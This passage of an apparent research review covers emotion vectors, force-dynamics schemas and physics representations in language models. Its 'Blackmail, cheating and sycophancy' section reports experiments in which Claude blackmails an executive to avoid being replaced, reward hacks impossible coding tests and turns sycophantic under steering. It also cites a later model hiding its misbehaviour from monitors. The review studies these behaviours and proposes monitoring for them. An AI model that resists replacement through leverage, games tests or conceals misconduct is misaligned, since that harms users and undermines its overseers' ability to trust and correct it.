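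Most of the link between emotion vectors and preferences seems to depend on valence. The more pleasant an emotion, the more strongly its vector's activity tended to correlate with Elo scores (r = 0.76). The correlation also tended to be stronger for calmer emotions than for more intense ones. This pattern may not hold in later models. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In Anthropic's tests, emotion readings on preferred tasks correlated with arousal at 0.35 to 0.43, but with valence at −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the vectors were tracking engagement rather than pleasure. The two analyses aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat the valence result as a general rule.

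### Blackmail, cheating and sycophancy

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in tests of serious misbehaviour. In one, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from its inbox that the company is about to replace it with another AI system and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair, which Alex could use to blackmail him. The researchers used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often to attempt blackmail.

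Another experiment gave Claude programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Passing the tests without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. One task asked for a function that adds up a list of 100,000 numbers faster than Python can. The test lists all contained evenly spaced numbers, so Claude could pass by using a formula that would give wrong answers for most other lists.

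The table shows how often Claude misbehaved in the blackmail scenario and the list task. Each column is a separate experiment, and the steering strength was 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

At twice this steering strength, the rate of reward hacking across seven programming tasks ranged from about 5% when the model was steered away from "desperate" to about 70% when it was steered towards it. Sofroniew and colleagues call this a fourteen-fold increase, but neither rate comes from an unsteered model.

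These changes are less likely to be due to confusion than the preference results, because the steering was only a tenth as strong. The effects also differed between emotions. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so valence alone can't explain the results. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and Claude then showed few moral reservations. Adding "angry" increased blackmail at low strengths but reduced it at higher ones. At a strength of 0.1, Claude was so enraged that it told the whole company about the affair, which gave away its leverage. That didn't count as blackmail, so a lower blackmail rate doesn't always mean better behaviour.

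Steering shows that desperation can lead to blackmail, but not that it caused the unsteered model's 22% blackmail rate. Steering away from "desperate" subtracts a fixed amount, which can push the activation past neutral towards the opposite of desperation. Removing the direction completely would better test whether Claude normally depends on it. Unsteered runs do provide some supporting evidence. Across six versions of the scenario, with 50 runs each, versions with more "desperate" activity tended to produce more blackmail. In an unsteered run of the list task, the "desperate" vector became more active as Claude's attempts failed and less active once its formula passed the checks.

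Claude's writing didn't always show the emotion. Steering away from "calm" produced capital letters and outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering towards "desperate" could increase cheating just as much while the reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Someone reading only the text would miss this, so Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is in use.

Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude suggested coincidence and proposed sealing a dated painting in front of a witness. With the "loving" vector added, it told the user that their art connects past, present and future "in ways beyond understanding".

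### The effect of assistant training

The vectors apply to any character, so Sofroniew and colleagues think Claude largely inherited them from pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learned to predict human text. To see what later training changed, they used the same vectors to compare the pretrained model with the finished assistant, recording activity just before each reply.

Later training made the representations of "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active and those of "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The changes on neutral questions and on emotionally difficult ones correlated at 0.90, so training seems to have shifted the general tone rather than the response to particular topics. The pretrained model, when asked how it felt about Anthropic possibly withdrawing it from service, wrote that it had no strong fear of being shut down. After the later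 training, it wrote that there might be "something unsettling about obsolescence".

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that post-training moved Claude away from both excessive enthusiasm and defensive hostility. Their comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in the pretrained and post-trained models. The consistent results support this assumption, but the researchers didn't test it by computing new vectors from the pretrained model.

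### Emotion circuits in Llama and Qwen

Steering with a vector doesn't show which parts of a model normally produce that vector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, looked for these parts in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome. None of the 480 descriptions contained explicit emotion words. They then instructed Llama to "always reply in" anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each emotion, they computed a difference of means, comparing the six versions of each description so that the event cancelled out.

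Next, they ranked the neurons in each MLP by how much each one pushed the activation along an emotion's direction. They also ranked attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer, by switching them off one at a time. Switching off the top two to four neurons in every layer sharply reduced activation along the emotion's direction, while switching off random neurons barely changed it.

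For each emotion, the researchers then built a circuit of about 560 neurons and attention heads, with more of them in the parts of the network that most influenced the final activation. Circuits for different emotions overlapped little in their neurons (about 0.06) but much more in their attention heads (0.45). The researchers removed the instruction about emotion and increased the activity of each circuit. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the tone of each reply matched the intended emotion, and the researchers checked its judgements by hand. They repeated the work on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

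| Method | Replies with the right tone, Llama | Replies with the right tone, Qwen (average of six emotions) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 98.96% | 91.7% |
| Adding the emotion's direction | 91.22% | 32.5% |
| Increasing the circuit's activity | 99.65% | 66.2%, at twice the strength |

The Llama result is close to perfect, but the method worked much less well on Qwen. Adding a direction to Qwen succeeded more than 92% of the time for happiness and surprise, but less than 5% for the other four emotions. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. Using the circuits worked better, but still succeeded only 18% of the time for anger.

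The evidence about Qwen's attention heads is also weak. Switching off one random head per layer reduced the emotion score by 128.5, more than the average reduction of 107.2 for the top-ranked heads. The evidence about Qwen's neurons is stronger, because switching off random neurons again had almost no effect.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the components are necessary and sufficient for emotional expression. The replies support sufficiency, at least in Llama. But the ablation tests measured only how far the activation lay along the emotion's direction, not whether the text still sounded emotional. The researchers chose neurons that pushed the activation along that direction, so switching them off was almost bound to reduce this measurement.

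The directions may also represent the instruction rather than the emotion. A probe separated the six emotions perfectly in the first layer, which is hard to explain unless attention had already carried over the emotion word from the instruction. If so, increasing a circuit's activity might be much like telling the model to sound angry, without writing the instruction in the prompt. Wang and colleagues take spontaneous exclamations such as "Whoa?!" as a sign that the model was generating emotion rather than complying with a request, but a model told to sound surprised might write the same thing.

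The circuits therefore seem to control the tone of replies, even making them angry in response to good news. The Tylenol experiment showed that Claude's vectors also responded to what was happening in the text, so they are better evidence that a model represents emotion concepts.

### The argument for "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for behaviour that resembles that of a person under the influence of an emotion and that depends on internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that Claude feels anything. Their argument has roughly four premises:

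1. Representing people's emotions makes it easier to predict what they write and do, so models learn such representations from human text.
2. An AI assistant is a character that the model writes, and the model uses the same representations for it as for other characters.
3. Changing these representations changes what the assistant does.
4. The assistant's behaviour changes in the way that the emotion would change a person's.

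Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Critics have mostly accepted that the vectors influence Claude, but they question whether emotion is the best explanation and whether the influence resembles what emotions do in people.

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that emotions have two core functions, helping people interpret a situation and reorganising how they respond to it. When someone is frightened, for example, their attention narrows to the threat, they make decisions faster and their body prepares to act. Goldenberg and Gross give Claude partial credit for the first function but not the second, because they argue that its emotion vectors only shift the output, as any other part of the context does.

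They also doubt that a consistent "fear" vector represents an emotional state. Brain imaging studies have failed to find a distinct, reliable pattern for each emotion, and activity varies between people and occasions. To them, a stable vector looks more like the learned meaning of a word. But the method averages all the stories about each emotion, so it always produces one vector per emotion, even if the individual cases vary widely. A single vector is therefore poor evidence that Claude represents every case of fear in the same way.

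The objection about reorganisation is harder to settle. Goldenberg and Gross point out that a transformer's processing has a fixed structure, and state that nothing in it corresponds to narrowed attention. However, the model calculates from its activations how much attention to give each earlier word, so an emotion vector could in principle shift attention towards words that describe a threat. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't measure this, but researchers could test it by adding the "afraid" vector and checking whether attention shifts in this way.

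According to Peiris, the Mythos Preview system card reports that adding negative emotion vectors made the model deliberate more, while adding positive ones made it take destructive actions more often. This is roughly the kind of change in processing that Goldenberg and Gross ask for, although they describe human fear as speeding up decisions about threats.

Peiris proposes another explanation for the results. Claude might represent situations, such as having few options left or being under observation, and continue the text to suit them. People describe such situations in emotional language, so vectors built from emotional stories would partly match these representations. The "desperate" vector would then stand for something like "an agent with no good options". Steering with it would still change behaviour, but by changing the situation Claude represents rather than an emotion.

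One piece of evidence for this view is that a "paranoia" vector and a "perfectionist" vector had the same effect in Mythos Preview, although perfectionism is a personality trait rather than an emotion. Both might simply put the model in a situation that calls for care. Peiris also cites a case where the model tried to prove something it couldn't. The "desperate" vector became more active during the attempts and less active when the model settled on a trivial approach. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then became more active as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion, because the model had achieved nothing.

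This last example is not very convincing, because people also feel satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. It is also unclear how far the two explanations differ. Many psychologists hold that emotions arise from how a person appraises a situation, including how much control they have over it, and having no good options comes close to being part of what desperation means.

The explanations still lead to different predictions about monitoring. Mythos Preview sometimes hid its misbehaviour. Anthropic analysed these episodes using SAE features for concealment and manipulation, but didn't report the activity of the emotion vectors, which Peiris suggests checking. If that activity doesn't change while the concealment features are active, a monitor that tracks only emotion vectors would miss some of the most important behaviour.

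Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, judges emotion vectors by four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for deciding whether a model represents a belief. Use, which requires the representation to affect the output, has the strongest support, although Zare notes that nobody has shown that the vectors coordinate attention, memory and readiness to act, as human emotions do. Coherence is only partly established, because researchers have not systematically tested whether the vectors respond the same way to rephrased text. Uniformity, which requires the same method to work across different subjects, is also unproven.

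The fourth standard, accuracy, doesn't apply to emotions, because an emotion can't be true or false in the way a belief can. It can only be appropriate to the situation or not. The rise in "terrified" at a dangerous dose is at least one example of an appropriate response.

Sofroniew and colleagues concede much of this. They describe their results as evidence that Claude represents emotion concepts and that these representations affect its behaviour. They argue that whether Claude also has emotions may not matter for predicting what it does. That seems right for short-term predictions, such as whether a model that keeps failing a test will cheat. But the comparison with people could be quite misleading for predictions that depend on an emotion lasting, such as whether Claude would hold a grudge.

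### What is missing compared with bodily affect

When a frightened person's heart speeds up, the brain senses the change through interoception. Some theories treat such bodily states as the basis of emotion. Claude has no heart, and its "afraid" vector responds to descriptions of a pounding heart instead. The study's closest example of an internal signal comes from a long coding session, where the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens of its allowance. The allowance really did limit what Claude could still do, but the vector responded as Claude put the shortage into words, much as it might respond to a character running out of money.

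Zare argues that this kind of signal is not enough for "emotional character", Zare's term for a stable set of emotional dispositions. The system would also need internal conditions that it has to regulate, so that events could be good or bad for it, as well as continuity over time and an integrated model of itself. Goldenberg and Gross don't require a biological body. For example, they say a group facing a shared threat can narrow its attention and speed up its decisions, although it has no single body. They find that Claude lacks the sustained change in processing.

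Engineers can give an agent a lasting emotional state by storing it outside the language model. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes agents with a separate record of valence, arousal and dominance. The record has inertia, so it changes gradually from one turn to the next. With moderate inertia, the agents recovered slowly from an upset, and with too much they became stuck in one state. This gives an agent something like a mood, but it follows rules the designers wrote, so it isn't evidence that a language model develops one by itself.

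Sofroniew and colleagues question whether a transformer needs a lasting emotional state, because attention lets it look back at earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant. This argument is reasonable for grief, which a reader can infer again from the bad news. It works less well for hunger, which grows while a person is thinking about something else. Unless the text mentions food or the passing of time, a model has nothing from which to infer hunger.

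Sofroniew and colleagues expect that the same method would find vectors for hunger and physical soreness. Their list of 171 emotions includes some bodily states, such as "sleepy", "tired" and "worn out". When they divided the vectors into ten groups, these fell in the same group as "bored", "depressed" and "listless". Claude may represent tiredness mainly as a kind of low mood, or ten groups may be too few to separate the two. Stories about people who are exhausted but delighted, such as runners who have just finished a marathon, would help distinguish these possibilities.

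## Force, resistance, balance and pressure as patterns of meaning

A push always involves two parties, whereas fear can involve just one person, so a model that represents force should keep track of which thing pushes, which resists and which prevails. Linguists have two detailed accounts of these patterns, one by Mark Johnson and one by Leonard Talmy. Researchers have mostly tested whether language models' ratings of phrases agree with people's, which is an easier task.

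### Johnson's types of force

Johnson divided force into several image schemas in 1987. De Giorgis (2024), in *May the FORCE be with Semantics*, lists eight of them. All eight have figurative uses as well as physical ones:

| Type | Pattern | Physical example | Figurative example |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPULSION | An outside force moves something along | The crowd swept her down the street | Guilt drove him to confess |
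| BLOCKAGE | A barrier stands in the way of a force | The car hit a wall | The committee blocked the plan |
| COUNTERFORCE | Two forces meet head-on | Two wrestlers push against each other | The ministers clashed |
| DIVERSION | One force turns another aside | Wind blew the boat off course | The question threw her off |
| REMOVAL OF RESTRAINT | A barrier goes, so a force can act | The gate opened and the dog ran out | The court lifted the ban |
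| ENABLEMENT | Something has the power to act and nothing stops it | She can lift the suitcase | He can afford to wait |
| ATTRACTION | One thing pulls another towards it | A magnet pulls a nail | The idea drew him in |
| REPULSION | One thing drives another away | Two magnets push each other apart | The proposal repelled her |

Johnson used these types to explain modal verbs. "You must leave" involves something like COMPULSION, "you may leave" implies that no barrier stands in the way, and "you can leave" expresses ENABLEMENT.

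Sources differ on which types of force belong on the list. In *Epistemic Feelings and the Psychological Foundations of Force Dynamics*, Romand (2025) counts only seven types in Johnson's book, without REPULSION, and quotes Johnson's remark that a fuller list would separate a single impact from steady, intermittent and fading forces. RESISTANCE is not on the list under that name, though BLOCKAGE and COUNTERFORCE both involve it. Later linguists regrouped the types. Clausner and Croft counted BALANCE as a type of force, Szwedek added PRESSURE and friction, and Hampe included none of these.

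Romand considers such lists largely arbitrary, because nobody has shown that speakers have these particular schemas in mind. COMPULSION, for example, seems to combine feelings of effort and constraint with an orientation towards some end, and effort is also part of almost every other type. A researcher who trains a classifier on one linguist's labels could therefore mark an answer wrong even though another linguist would accept it. Romand would replace the schemas with combinations of feelings, such as effort and resistance. If that is right, a model could reproduce every label without having any of the feelings that make up the schemas.

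### Talmy's agonist and antagonist

Talmy's scheme builds many patterns from a few parts. The agonist is the thing whose behaviour is in question, and the antagonist is the thing that acts on it. The agonist has a tendency of its own, either towards action (such as motion) or towards rest. What happens depends on that tendency and on which party is stronger:

outcome = the agonist's tendency, if the antagonist is weaker or out of the way

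outcome = the opposite of that tendency, if the antagonist is stronger and in the way

These rules separate sentences that describe the same visible event:

| Sentence | Tendency of the ball (agonist) | Antagonist | Stronger party | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball kept rolling because of the wind | Rest | Wind | Wind | Motion |
| The ball kept rolling despite the grass | Motion | Grass | Ball | Motion |
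| The wind made the ball roll | Rest | Wind | Wind | Motion |
| The fence prevented the ball from rolling away | Motion | Fence | Fence | Rest |
| She let the ball roll | Motion | The woman, who could have held it | She does not use her strength | Motion |

A film of the first two scenes could show the same movement. The scenes differ in what the ball would have done by itself. In "because of the wind", the ball would have stopped, but the wind overcame that tendency. In "despite the grass", the ball would have kept moving, and the grass was too weak to stop it.

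"Made" differs from "kept" in the third sentence because the wind starts the motion instead of sustaining it. "Prevent" describes the opposite change, in which something that tends to move is held at rest. "Let" requires an antagonist that stops blocking the ball or never blocks it, so the ball does what it already tended to do.

The contrast between "make" and "let" shows what force dynamics adds to a simpler idea of causation. *The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality* (2024), a survey, describes Talmy's model alongside the counterfactual theory, which holds roughly that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without it. Both "the wind made the ball roll" and "the woman let the ball roll" fit the counterfactual theory, because the ball would not have rolled without the wind or if the woman had held on to it. A model that had learned only which events depend on which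 others could therefore treat "make" and "let" alike. To distinguish them, it would also need to represent the ball's own tendency to roll or stay still.

A list of verbs isn't enough to identify these patterns. The psychologist Phillip Wolff reduced them to three kinds of causal meaning, which *Guided Generation of Cause and Effect* (2021) lists as CAUSE, ENABLE and PREVENT. A word list in *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events* (2016) puts "force" under CAUSE and "enable" under ENABLE, but marks "let", "help", "keep" and "stop" as ambiguous. "Keep" is ambiguous because the wind can keep a ball rolling and a fence can keep it from rolling. The same list puts both "hinder" and "prevent" under PREVENT, although long grass can hinder a ball without preventing it from crossing the lawn. Talmy's scheme distinguishes these two verbs by which party is stronger.

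### Balance and pressure as separate patterns

The four concepts in this section's title overlap, so narrow definitions are useful. Force is the action of one thing on another that tends to move it, stop it or change its shape. Resistance is a thing's opposition to a force acting on it. Pressure is a sustained push against a surface or boundary, which can continue without anything moving. Balance, as in the earlier examples, is a state in which opposing forces or weights offset one another.

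BALANCE fits awkwardly into Talmy's scheme because the basic patterns, as Romand describes them, always set two unequal forces against each other, and the two sides of a level seesaw are equal. PRESSURE fits better, but the scheme doesn't single it out. For example, a book on a desk tends to fall, but it stays where it is because the desk is stronger. This contact involves at least three schemas in the definitions that Wicke and Wachowiak reproduce from an earlier experiment. PRESSURE is the book pressing on the desk, SUPPORT is the desk holding up the book, and CONSTRAINT is the desk limiting where the book can move.

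A representation of such relations therefore needs separate places for the two parties. *Grounding the Lexical Semantics of Verbs in Visual Perception* (Siskind, 2001) describes LEONARD, a vision system whose notation has these places by design. In one video, a hand lifts a red block off a green one. LEONARD records SUPPORTS(green block, red block), followed by ATTACHED(hand, red block), and classifies that sequence as "pick up". Swapping the two blocks in the first formula would describe a different situation. Siskind uses "force dynamics" more narrowly than Talmy, for support, contact and attachment only. He points out that these relations are invisible and that the system has to infer them from physical knowledge, such as that unsupported objects fall.

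Two phrases from the "stand" experiment differ in how much they involve BALANCE and RESISTANCE. In "the clock stands on the mantle", the shelf supports the clock, which stays upright because its weight is over its base. BALANCE therefore applies, but RESISTANCE hardly does, since nothing is pushing the clock over. In "to stand firm", someone withstands an opposing push, so RESISTANCE is central. BALANCE matters only to the extent that the person braces to avoid falling.

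"Stand on shaky ground" differs from the other two phrases because it involves a threat to balance but no opponent. If an internal feature responded equally to all three phrases, it might represent force in general, or stability, or just the word "stand".

### Ratings of "stand" and "on"

Wicke and Wachowiak carried out the fullest early comparison of models and people on these schemas, using human ratings from two older experiments. In the 1994 "stand" experiment described earlier, 27 students rated how strongly 32 phrases related to RESISTANCE, BALANCE and three other schemas, from 1 to 7. The original researchers also collected ratings for versions without "stand", such as "to hold firm" for "to stand firm". In a 2001 experiment, 24 students rated sentences with "on", including "the vase is on the table" and "the boss is on my neck", for PRESSURE, SUPPORT, CONSTRAINT and two other schemas.

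Each prompt gave the model a short explanation of the schema, followed by one phrase. For example, the prompt defined RESISTANCE as "the experience of your body opposing some external force". Wicke and Wachowiak wrote their own instructions because the original ones were unavailable. They chose wordings that made the models answer with a number from 1 to 7. They did not compare these numbers with people's ratings when choosing, so the choice of prompt could not favour agreement. They then calculated rank correlations, which compare how a model and the students ranked the phrases.

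| Schema | Phrases | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3, tuned to follow instructions | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISTANCE | With "stand" | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| RESISTANCE | "Stand" replaced | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| BALANCE | With "stand" | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| BALANCE | "Stand" replaced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| SUPPORT | With "on" | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| CONSTRAINT | With "on" | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
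| PRESSURE | With "on" | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.37 |

GPT-4's ratings for RESISTANCE were close to people's and remained close when another expression replaced "stand", so the result doesn't depend on what GPT-4 had learned about that verb. Its agreement with people on BALANCE was much weaker, but the figures are imprecise because there were only 32 phrases. A rough calculation gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.7 for BALANCE and 0.65 to 0.9 for RESISTANCE.

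Oddly, GPT-4 did far worse on PRESSURE than the older GPT-3 model and the smaller Llama model. The number of phrases does not easily explain such a large difference, and Wicke and Wachowiak offer no explanation. GPT-4 may have taken the definition too literally. The prompt introduced PRESSURE only through the example of a book on a desk, and a literal reader would give low scores to sentences such as "the boss is on my neck". This would fit GPT-4's behaviour in the "stand" experiment, where many of its largest errors were ratings of 1 or 2 for phrases that people rated higher.

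The models also tended to choose ratings at the ends of the scale, although Llama 2 mostly gave either 4 or 7, and a GPT-3 model without instruction tuning rated nearly everything 4. A rank correlation is less informative when many phrases share a rating. Using the probabilities of all seven numbers instead of only the most likely one would probably not have helped, because it changed the instruction-tuned GPT-3 model's ratings by only 0.39 points on average.

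Part of the problem was that the models, unlike the students, could not compare phrases. In the earlier clock example, GPT-4's BALANCE rating moved much closer to people's once the prompt also contained "stand in awe". Its rating for "stand in awe" was 2 both times, so that phrase seems to have given it a point of comparison. Wicke and Wachowiak tried putting the whole list into one prompt, but the models often repeated the same answers for every item.

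The human averages are uncertain too, because they come from ratings that two small groups of American undergraduates gave more than twenty years ago. The published experiments may also have been in the models' training data, although Wicke and Wachowiak think it unlikely that a model could have extracted the results.

These results describe models from 2022 and 2023, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with newer ones. The closest study, *Sensorimotor Regularities as Alignment between Humans and Large Language Models* (Li, Hu and Kristensson, 2025), compared image schemas in the language of people and three models. The models' schemas were highly human-like, but there was less agreement on which schemas go with particular concepts, and the models didn't combine schemas as people do. That is a significant weakness for a phrase such as "stand firm", which may combine RESISTANCE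 and BALANCE.

*Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) found a similar weakness with metaphors. Three GPT models rated 687 Italian and English items for properties such as familiarity. Their familiarity ratings correlated moderately to strongly with people's, but less well for metaphors that draw heavily on the senses and movement. All of these studies compare outputs, so they can't show whether a model represents a pattern of force or has learned which phrases people associate with words such as "resistance".

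### Classifiers for image schemas

Training a classifier gives somewhat more direct evidence about a model's internal representations. Wicke and Wachowiak describe earlier work by Wachowiak and Gromann (2022), who trained the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa to assign each sentence to one of eight image schemas. Its accuracy was between 57% and 80%, depending on the language. If the eight labels were equally common, random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

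The result shows that sentences contain enough information for a model to learn the experts' labels. But Wachowiak and Gromann fine-tuned the model itself on more than 1,000 labelled examples, instead of training only a probe. This makes it hard to know whether the model already represented the schemas or learned to during fine-tuning.

The labels also leave out most of what matters about force. A classifier could correctly give both earlier sentences about the flood and the wall the same force label without recording which thing was pushing. Experts also collected or wrote the labeled sentences to illustrate schemas, so the cues may be clearer than in ordinary text.

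### A probe for direct and indirect causes

The closest internal test of a force pattern concerns the difference between "Larry stopped the car" and "Larry caused the car to stop". The first suggests that he used the brake, and the second that he did something less direct, such as throwing an obstacle into the road. In experiments by Wolff, people who saw one thing act directly on another chose the shorter form about 58% of the time and the longer form about 38%. When something came between cause and effect, they chose the longer form about 85% of the time and the shorter form about 5%.

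*Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu, 2026) looked for this distinction in DeBERTa, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. The study used 15 verbs that allow both forms, such as "melt", "open" and "sink", and trained a linear probe at each of the model's 24 layers. The probe did no better than chance on the starting vectors, but in layers 4 to 11 it separated sentences such as "the chef melted the butter" from "the chef caused the butter to melt" with 100% accuracy.

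A control showed that this result meant little. Butnaru and colleagues replaced "caused" with "wanted", "watched", "allowed" or "expected", which keeps the grammar of the longer sentence but removes the suggestion of an indirect cause. Probes could still separate these sentences from the short form, with accuracies of 87.5% to 97.5%, so the original probe had probably learned to detect the second verb. The control score was lower at layer 4, which they see as a possible trace of something specific to causation, but they don't treat it as a positive finding.

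One of the control verbs, "allowed", expresses a force pattern in Talmy's scheme: the butter tends to melt and the chef doesn't intervene. With "caused", the butter would have stayed solid without the chef. The two sentences have the same grammar but differ in what the butter tends to do, so comparing them with each other would be a more informative test than comparing either with "the chef melted the butter".

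Butnaru and colleagues also measured whether DeBERTa's vectors placed longer sentences like "Larry caused the car to stop" closer to descriptions of a direct cause, such as pressing the brake, or an indirect one. The direct cause was closer in 29 of 30 cases, the opposite of what people's choices would suggest. But the similarities averaged about 0.999 out of 1, so the differences were tiny. In the published example, the indirect description is also longer and has an extra clause, which could account for its greater distance.

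The models' answers didn't reflect the distinction either. The researchers asked DeBERTa whether each form implied that someone had acted in a normal, direct way or in an unusual, indirect one. DeBERTa's output was "neutral" for all 188 questions. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite also gave "neutral" every time at first, but it matched all 188 expected answers once the prompt explained the principle and gave the Larry sentences as examples, so it can apply a rule given in the prompt. "Neutral" is also a defensible answer, as Butnaru and colleagues acknowledge, because neither sentence strictly rules out any way of stopping a car.

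### Circuits for semantic roles

Researchers have had more success with semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom, where and with what. These roles include the agent, which acts, and the patient, which is acted on. They should help a model tell whether the flood pushed the wall or the wall pushed the flood.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small models on Wikipedia text and tested whether they had learned semantic roles. Given a sentence such as "The dog took a long walk in the park" and the question "Who took a walk?", the system had to mark the answer in the sentence. The researchers froze the transformer layers and trained only the starting vectors for tokens and a simple output stage. The largest model scored 44.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers. The same design scored 26.1 with random,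 untrained layers and 65.8 when all the parameters could change.

Learning to predict text had evidently given the frozen layers some useful information about roles, because the starting vectors alone can't distinguish "the dog bit the child" from "the child bit the dog", which contain the same words. But the scores combine questions about who, what, where and when, and the trained starting vectors may account for part of the success. Griffiths and Musolesi also report neurons that respond selectively to agents. Switching them off harmed performance in the smaller models, but in the larger ones these neurons seemed to interfere with the task.

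Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, looked for the parts of a model that handle particular semantic roles. They gave models pairs of unfinished sentences. "The courier delivered the package to the" can continue with "office", a goal, and "The courier delivered the package with the" can continue with "truck", an instrument. They then estimated how much each connection between attention heads and MLPs contributed to the right continuation, and kept the 200 strongest connections as a circuit.

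In Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the 20 most important components accounted for 89% to 92% of the estimated contribution. This concentration seems partly due to the selection of components, since the circuits contained only 31 to 36 by the end of training. Different roles used largely different components. About half of the most important components also appeared in a Llama model of similar size, though the connections between them were mostly different.

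Some evidence suggested that the circuits represent more than a single preposition. The circuits for location and instrument worked about as well when the researchers paraphrased the wording that signals the role. But the evidence that models need the circuits varied, and the circuit for beneficiaries never met the paper's threshold for being indispensable.

Aljaafari and colleagues tested eight roles: beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, location, time and topic. They did not test agent or patient, so the circuits can't show how a model tracks who pushes whom.

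A language model could have a perfect circuit for agents and patients and still not represent force. In "she made the ball roll" and "she let the ball roll", the woman has the same role in both sentences, and so does the ball, but the ball's tendency is different. Roles also don't correspond neatly to Talmy's two parties. In "the ball kept rolling despite the grass", the grass is the antagonist, although it wouldn't normally count as an agent.

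### The missing direct study

No published study appears to have isolated a direction, feature or circuit for force dynamics or for BALANCE in a language model. The closest candidate is the self-motion feature that Chlapanis and colleagues found in Gemma. It seems to respond to forceful events, but they did not test whether it distinguishes a push from resistance to the push.

The gap may be partly due to a lack of suitable material. Researchers who study emotion can start with a list of emotion words and decades of human ratings, while force requires labels for two parties, a tendency and an outcome. De Giorgis had Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce 100 verbs of force, each with an example sentence, and experts reviewed the results. In two of the examples, a firefighter pushes against a heavy door and a hydraulic press compresses a sheet of metal. The collection covers only physical forces, because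 De Giorgis regarded many social and psychological ones as metaphorical extensions. It could supply the literal half of a test that compares literal and figurative force, but someone would still have to label which party is stronger and what the other would have done by itself.

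## Physical force and energy as quantities inside a model

Talmy's scheme records which party is stronger, while physics also gives the size of each force. At a pressure of five bar, a fluid pushes on a valve of ten square centimetres with a force of 500 newtons, and doubling the area doubles the force. A sensor on the valve could track that force without any language. A model trained only on political news could learn that pressure mounts and that ministers resist it until they give way, but it would contain nothing it could use to calculate the force on the valve. Skill with words about force is therefore poor evidence that a model tracks a physical magnitude, and vice versa.

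### Energy in a language model

The closest search for such a magnitude in a language model was for energy. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave the open model Qwen3-14B the written positions of three masses in a line, with a spring between each neighbouring pair. In the prompt, they described the system and told the model to act as a physics simulator, but they didn't mention energy or give the values of the masses or the stiffness of the springs.

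The model saw a history of 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 time steps and forecast the next 32. At each forecast step, the researchers supplied the true positions of the first two masses, so the model predicted only the third. Its forecasts improved as the history grew longer. Some failed badly and collapsed to a nearly constant value. The researchers ran 500 trajectories to collect at least 20 such failures, and compared 20 of them with 20 good forecasts.

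They recorded the residual stream just before the model wrote the third position. Each activation consists of 5,120 numbers, or coordinates, and the researchers calculated how closely each coordinate followed a physical quantity Q:

ρ(h_j, Q) = | cov(h_j, Q) / (σ(h_j) × σ(Q)) |

Here h_j is the value of coordinate j, cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. The result is the ordinary correlation without its sign, so it runs from 0 to 1. With 20 trajectories of 32 steps, each correlation rests on 640 pairs of values. The main quantities were:

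kinetic energy T = sum of ½ × mass × speed²

potential energy V = sum of ½ × spring stiffness × (change in the spring's length)²

total energy E = T + V

Song and colleagues also tested the Lagrangian (T − V), the position and velocity of the third mass, and the squares of both. They plotted the 30 highest correlations at each of 11 layers.

The correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and the Lagrangian were weak in early layers and strongest around the middle of the model. They grew with the length of the history and were higher for good forecasts than for failed ones. Total energy correlated substantially with some coordinates in every layer, while random values on the same scale did not. Correlations with the position of the third mass were similar at every depth and higher for failed forecasts. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the peak correlation with the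 Lagrangian rose with model size. The correlations followed quite different patterns across the layers of two other model families, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3.

To test whether the energy-related coordinates matter to the forecast, the researchers calculated an attribution for each one:

attribution = | (∂S/∂h_j) × h_j |

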